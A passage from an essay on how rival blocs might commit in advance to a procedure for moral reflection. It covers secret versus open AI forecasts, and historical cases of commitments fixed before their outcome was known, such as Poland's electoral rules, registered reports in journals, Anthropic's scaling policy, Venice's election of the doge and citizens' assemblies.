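|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the table, and the blocs pick blindly | 5.33 | 5 | 2.67 | 13 |
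| Only A sees the table and proposes X | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Everyone sees the table and the majority decides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

With the secret forecast, B gets 4 points less than with a blind pick, and the total is 1 point lower. Without any ban, everyone would see the table, and Z would win a majority vote. By these figures, a ban that only A can evade is worse than no ban, and even a perfect ban gives a lower total than open forecasts.

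The result depends on which bloc gets the secret forecast. If only C had it, C would propose Z and the total would be 15. If each bloc were equally likely to get it, the total would average 13, the same as a blind pick. But a bloc is more likely to get a forecast if it owns powerful AI systems, employs the people who build them, or has fewer scruples about breaking the rule.

Such a bloc may also be the strongest supporter of a ban. If A expects to evade the ban, it expects to get 9 under it and only 5 with open forecasts. C does better with open forecasts whether or not A evades the ban. B gets 5 either with open forecasts or under a ban that A obeys, but only 1 if A evades it, so even a small chance of evasion gives B a reason to prefer open forecasts.

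B and C can protect themselves by refusing another bloc's proposal and rolling a die instead. A then gains nothing from its secret, and the total returns to 13 on average. Offering a die roll also partly tests A's honesty. If A knows nothing that distinguishes the procedures, it should value X and the die roll equally. If it strongly resists the roll, it may have seen a forecast, but it may also sincerely think that assemblies reason better, so its resistance would not prove that it had cheated.

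### Giving everyone the forecasts

The alternative to a ban is to give every bloc the same forecasts at the same time. A bloc would then gain less from secret forecasting, because it could learn only what the public forecasts had missed. Everyone could also see whether a procedure was likely to end in disaster. Under a ban, that warning might never appear, or might reach only those who broke the ban.

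The total of 15 requires a compromise such as Z. If X and Y are the only options, A and C prefer X, so a majority vote adopts it, for a total of 12. A would have achieved the same result in secret. Under an honest ban, a blind pick between X and Y would also total 12 but would give B an average of 5 instead of 1, so the ban would protect B better than open forecasts would.

The total of 15 also depends on the blocs accepting a majority vote. If the choice needs everyone's consent, A can hold out for X and B for Y. Suppose a deadlock would leave each bloc with 2 points, a total of 6. Open forecasts would still give a higher expected total than an honest ban if the chance of deadlock was below 2/9, or about 22%. If A was certain to evade the ban, that limit would rise to 1/3. So the case for open forecasts is strongest if the blocs have already agreed on a voting rule and on how to add options,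 and much weaker if each bloc has a veto.

A legal right to make forecasts would not give everyone equal access. A French association of producers and users of databases told Ludet's group that free access to court decisions had mostly benefited those with the technical and financial means to use them. Similarly, if the blocs received only the data and the right to run simulations, A could still learn more than C. The blocs would do better to fund a few independent forecasting teams, publish the methods and results in full, and pay for each bloc's own experts to check them.

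Publication could also let a forecaster choose the winner of a close vote, as in the earlier example of a nearly even assembly. Several teams with different methods would make this harder, though members might still follow a forecast that all the teams shared. The blocs could publish everything before choosing a procedure, then impose a short blackout while the assembly met. Blackouts have some record of working for this kind of task, where publication is visible and the restriction ends with the vote.

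Blocs would also be tempted to break earlier commitments if forecasts were open, and sooner than under a ban. But under a leaky ban, the bloc with the best information would face the same temptation, and the others would not know to guard against it.

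## Observation: rules fixed in advance and assemblies chosen by lot

The blocs will eventually learn who has lost, whatever they decide about forecasts, and an early commitment is worth making only if the losers then keep it. Governments, scientific journals and an AI company have fixed rules before seeing their effects, and several governments have handed decisions to people chosen by lot. None of them was choosing a procedure for moral reflection, but their experience is the best available evidence about which commitments last.

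### Electoral rules in new democracies

In the spring of 1989 Poland's communist government negotiated the rules of a partly free election with the opposition movement Solidarity. The communists and their allies reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house and opened the rest, along with every seat in a new Senate, to competition. Neither side had a recent free election to go by, and the communists expected to do respectably. Solidarity won every open seat in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate.

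The government had also put 35 prominent figures on a national list without opponents. Each needed half the votes, and only two got them. The law had no provision for filling the other 33 seats, so the government changed it between the two rounds of voting, and Solidarity accepted the change. A few weeks later, enough Solidarity members stayed away or spoiled their ballots to let the communist leader, General Jaruzelski, become president by the smallest possible margin. Solidarity had good reasons to be lenient, since the communists still controlled the army and police and Solidarity was likely to win further elections. The communists lost their reserved majority anyway when their smaller allies changed sides that summer.

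Politicians across the region had similar trouble predicting results. *Institutionalization of Electoral and Party Systems* explains that market reforms had made people less sure where their interests lay, few organisations linked voters to parties, and ambitious newcomers could easily enter politics.

Poland's parliament misjudged its own rules in 1993. The previous election had put 29 parties and groups into the lower house, so parliament denied seats to any party with less than 5% of the vote. Many of its members belonged to small right-wing parties, which then failed to unite, and about a third of all votes went to parties that won no seats. Two parties with roots in the communist period took nearly two-thirds of the seats with about 36% of the vote. Riker expected losers to attack the rules, but these losers no longer had the seats to do so, and Poland still has the 5% threshold.

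Shvetsova's *Endogenous Selection of Institutions and Their Exogenous Effects* asks whether a rule can have effects of its own when the political forces it shapes also chose it. If politicians always foresaw whom a rule would favour, the rule would mostly reflect who was strong when they adopted it. The Polish threshold did more than that, because it removed many of the parties that were in parliament when it was adopted.

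Belarus shows what can happen when one side is confident of winning. Prime Minister Vyacheslav Kebich was the favourite when parliament created a powerful presidency in March 1994. Alexander Lukashenko won the office that July with about 80% of the second-round vote, and two years later he used a referendum to enlarge its powers. *A Politics of Institutional Choice*, which examines Belarus and three other cases closely, traces differences in presidential power across 24 post-communist countries to the favourite's bargaining strength and to uncertainty about who would win. A favourite wants a strong office, while rivals who might lose want a weak one. Bloc A would behave like Kebich's supporters if it trusted a bad forecast.

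Many of the region's rules did not last. *Post-communism and the abandonment of mixed-member electoral systems* describes countries that had adopted mixed systems in the 1990s, which fill some seats from local districts and others from party lists. Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Macedonia and Ukraine later switched to party lists alone while their elections were competitive. Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan made the same switch under authoritarian control, apparently to reduce competition. Ukraine returned to a mixed system in 2012 and Russia in 2016.

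In *Regime Diversity and Electoral Systems in Post-Communism*, Bielasiak compared 28 former communist states from 1989 to 2005. Democratic and semi-authoritarian governments tended to choose proportional rules, which give smaller parties a share of the seats, while authoritarian governments used restrictive majority rules. This fits the idea that people share power more readily when they are unsure of winning. But the governments differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much uncertainty affected their choice of rules.

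### Rules that take effect later

Vermeule describes delay as a way to keep officials from knowing who will benefit, but it has sometimes worked even when the beneficiaries were known. The American constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and also forbade any earlier amendment of that clause. The delegates knew whom the clause favoured, because South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on it. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed.

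Legal entrenchment kept this bargain in place, which harmed people who had no part in it. Blocs that fix a reflection procedure early could likewise harm anyone they leave out, so their agreement may not be worth keeping even if it lasts.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays changes in congressional pay until after an election, has proved easier to get round. Congress had already set up automatic annual rises in a 1989 law, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1994 that they did not breach the amendment. Members can therefore receive a rise without voting for one. From 2010 they repeatedly voted to block the rises, probably more because they feared voters' anger than because of the amendment.

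### Journals that accept papers before the results exist

Researchers can count many similar commitments in science, which is rarely possible in politics. Editors of an ordinary journal see a study's results before deciding whether to publish it, which gives researchers a reason to find something striking. For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods first. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer registered reports.

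Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because journals suppress fewer negative results, or researchers produce fewer false positives, when journals promise to publish before the results are known.

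The 52-point gap probably overstates what the promise achieves. If ordinary researchers got positive results 44% of the time and published all of them, they would have to hide about 97% of their negative results for 96% of their published results to be positive. Some do hide negative results, and others adjust their analysis until it gives a positive answer. But researchers also choose which format to use, and someone testing a doubtful idea has more reason to want a guarantee of publication.

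Preregistration is a weaker commitment, in which researchers deposit a dated plan in a public archive but no journal promises to publish the results. Schäfer and Schwarz found in 2019 that 64% of preregistered psychology studies reported a positive result, compared with 79% of others. This gap is smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, as one would expect from a weaker commitment, though the samples differ and the two gaps are not strictly comparable.

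Researchers often depart from these plans. Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Most departures concerned the number of participants, the reasons for excluding people, and the statistical analysis.

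More seriously, medical researchers sometimes change the outcome by which they judge a treatment. The COMPare project, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre, compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. In 58 of them, it found unreported outcomes or undisclosed new ones serious enough to justify a letter asking for a correction. The journals published 23 of the letters.

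Some departures are honest, since participants drop out and planned analyses turn out to be unsuitable. But these figures suggest that publishing a plan does little by itself to make people follow it. A registered report has a reviewer who approved the plan and later compares the finished paper with it. In return, the journal gives up its freedom to reject a dull result, which does it little harm because it publishes hundreds of other papers. The blocs could appoint a similar referee before they start, but they would not have hundreds of other verdicts to make up for an unwelcome one.

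### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability with levels of protection. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause development or delay release.

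The company made this commitment without knowing how burdensome it would be. According to Anthropic (2026), language models were then essentially chat interfaces. The company deliberately left the higher levels of protection mostly undefined and hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time anyone needed them.

The pledge also allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let it consider weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time.

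It did so in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It says that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

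Anthropic gives three further reasons. First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

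Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in his forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed the next threshold could have obliged the company to stop. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Any commitment with a trigger can create similar pressure. If the blocs agreed to abandon a procedure once it proved unsound, the bloc that was winning would be under pressure to call it sound.

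Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable, but object that Anthropic had let people rely on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an employee who told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that the company gained support from this impression, and that breaking the promise makes later promises harder to trust, even if breaking it was right.

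Karnofsky replies that the text always allowed revisions and that he never expected such policies to produce a long voluntary pause. He concedes that the policy could easily seem like a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Both sides could be right, because a promise can leave its maker legally free to withdraw it and still persuade other people to change their plans. The blocs would be changing their plans in this way if they signed an early agreement.

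Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that the eleven other companies with similar policies may now weaken theirs. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep. They also point out that the company did not lower any protection already in force.

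The new policy replaced the pledge with public goals, regular reports on risk and some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it can too. These promises resemble the behaviour of the students in Milan and Trento, who mostly kept a fair rule when they expected others to. The promises also depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

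The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is the ninth in under three years. But the company has kept at least one of its softer promises. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, almost three months early.

Then, in November 2026, Anthropic slowed down though no pledge required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained AI to research future ones. Its chief executive called the delays costly and said no particular danger had prompted the six-week postponement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,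 Part 2*, still regards a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers must slow down enough to proceed safely.

This counts against the harshest prediction, that Anthropic would never accept a costly delay without a binding pledge. Mowshowitz had promised to admit his mistake publicly if the company paused for an extended and costly period, though people could disagree about whether six weeks is long enough. For the blocs, the timing matters more than the length, because in February nobody outside the company could have counted on a pause in November. A party that does the right thing when it chooses may be admirable, but the others cannot plan around it as they could around a commitment.

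### Drawing lots for the doge

Venice used lots to choose its head of state, the doge, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The Great Council, made up of the city's nobles, drew 30 of its members by lot and then reduced them to nine by another draw. The nine named 40 people, who were cut to 12 by lot. The 12 named 25, who were cut to nine by lot, and those nine named 45, who were cut to 11 by lot. The 11 named the 41 electors who chose the doge, and at least 25 of them had to agree.

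The draws made it hard to know whom to bribe or threaten, and the votes between draws kept out people whom nobody trusted. Anyone nominated by the first nine electors needed the approval of seven of them. A faction that made up 60% of the council had only about a 23% chance of holding at least seven of those nine places, and it still faced the later draws.

The nobles kept to this arrangement through about 75 elections, or one every seven years. A family that lost could reasonably hope to do better next time. The doge's power also shrank over time, because each doge swore an oath limiting it and officials revised the oath between reigns. The losers therefore gave up an honour much more than control of the state. Unlike the blocs, the nobles all belonged to one small ruling class and broadly agreed about how Venice should be run.

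### Modern citizens' assemblies

Modern governments have chosen people by lot to give advice. The three assemblies below differ in what the authorities had promised to do with that advice.

| Assembly | Who set the question | Members | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | Provincial government | 160, drawn from the electoral roll, with a man and a woman from each district and two Indigenous members | Replace the voting system with the single transferable vote | 57.7% support in a referendum that required 60% |
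| Ireland, 2016–17, on abortion | Parliament | 99, whom a polling company recruited to match the population | Replace the constitution's near-total ban and allow abortion more widely | 66.4% support for repeal in a referendum, and a new law in 2018 |
| France, 2019–20, on climate | President and prime minister | 150, recruited through random telephone numbers and matched to the population | 149 measures for cutting emissions | The president rejected three, and parliament weakened or left out many others |

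British Columbia's assembly comes closest to what the blocs would ask of a randomly selected group, because its members had to choose a procedure for making later decisions. The Liberal Party had won the most votes in 1996 but lost the election under the existing electoral system, and it promised an assembly while in opposition. In 2001 the same system gave it 77 of the 79 seats. The party still held the assembly, even though it now benefited from the existing rules. The organisers excluded politicians from the draw, and after almost a year of study and hearings the members voted 146 to 7 to recommend a new electoral system.

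The government had set the 60% threshold before it knew what the assembly would recommend. A simple majority would have adopted the new system, so the threshold mattered as much as the assembly's work. In a second vote in 2009, only 39% supported the change. The government kept its promise to hold a vote both times, but that is much easier than keeping a promise to accept an unknown verdict.

Irish politicians had avoided the issue of abortion for years, and passing it to an assembly let them put off a politically risky decision. Opinion polls already suggested that most voters wanted some change, but the assembly went further than many politicians expected. Of the members who voted, 87% rejected keeping the existing constitutional provision in full, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations. The constitution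 required a referendum to change the ban, so the final decision belonged to voters rather than the assembly or the government.

An earlier Irish convention, a third of whose members were politicians, had a more uneven record. Its recommendation of same-sex marriage led to a successful referendum in 2015. It also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government agreed to hold a referendum on this but later dropped the plan. No law required the government to go ahead with the referendum, and few voters held it responsible for not doing so.

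France's convention was given the strongest promise but had the weakest means of enforcing it. President Emmanuel Macron had asked for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He said he would pass the proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. After reading them, he rejected a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. When the members met again in 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of ten. Macron had made his commitment publicly, before he knew what the members would propose, and he still abandoned part of it.

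Governments have also begun to ask such groups about AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it brought together 60 randomly selected residents to advise on European AI policy. The panel showed that people chosen by lot can discuss AI, but because its role was only advisory, it did not test whether a government would obey such a group.

### What kept the promises in place

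Legal entrenchment has the best record among these cases, but mostly where the law named a specific action and a separate body could block a breach. Congress could not ban the slave trade early without courts and states objecting, and no Irish government could rewrite the constitution alone. Great powers that shared a reflection procedure would have no body above them to block a breach.

Publicity helped less than one might hope. It may have kept congressional pay down, because voters cared about it and could easily see a breach. It did not stop Macron or Anthropic. Both could explain why circumstances had changed, and many reasonable people accepted at least part of the explanation. The party that loses a moral verdict will nearly always have such an explanation, because it can say that the procedure went wrong.

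Venice's nobles and Poland's negotiators expected further dealings, and journals always have other papers to consider. In Venice and in the journals, a single loss was also small. The two effects are hard to separate, since people who meet often usually have less at stake each time. If the blocs were choosing one procedure for an irreversible decision, they would have a lot to lose and no further dealings to expect.

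These cases don't show how often early commitments succeed. Historians remember constitutions that lasted, but negotiations that collapsed before anyone signed leave fewer traces, and private promises can lapse unnoticed. Suppose people make 100 such promises and keep half of them. If records survive of 90% of the kept promises and 30% of the broken ones, a historian will find 45 kept and 15 broken, and conclude that people keep three-quarters of them.

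The opposite bias is also possible, since a famous pledge attracts more attention when somebody breaks it. Even the count of registered reports leaves out those that were never published, some of which researchers may have withdrawn because they disliked the results. Trial registries come closest to solving the problem, because they list each plan before anyone knows whether the researchers will keep to it. A register of public promises to accept an unknown verdict would allow the same kind of count.
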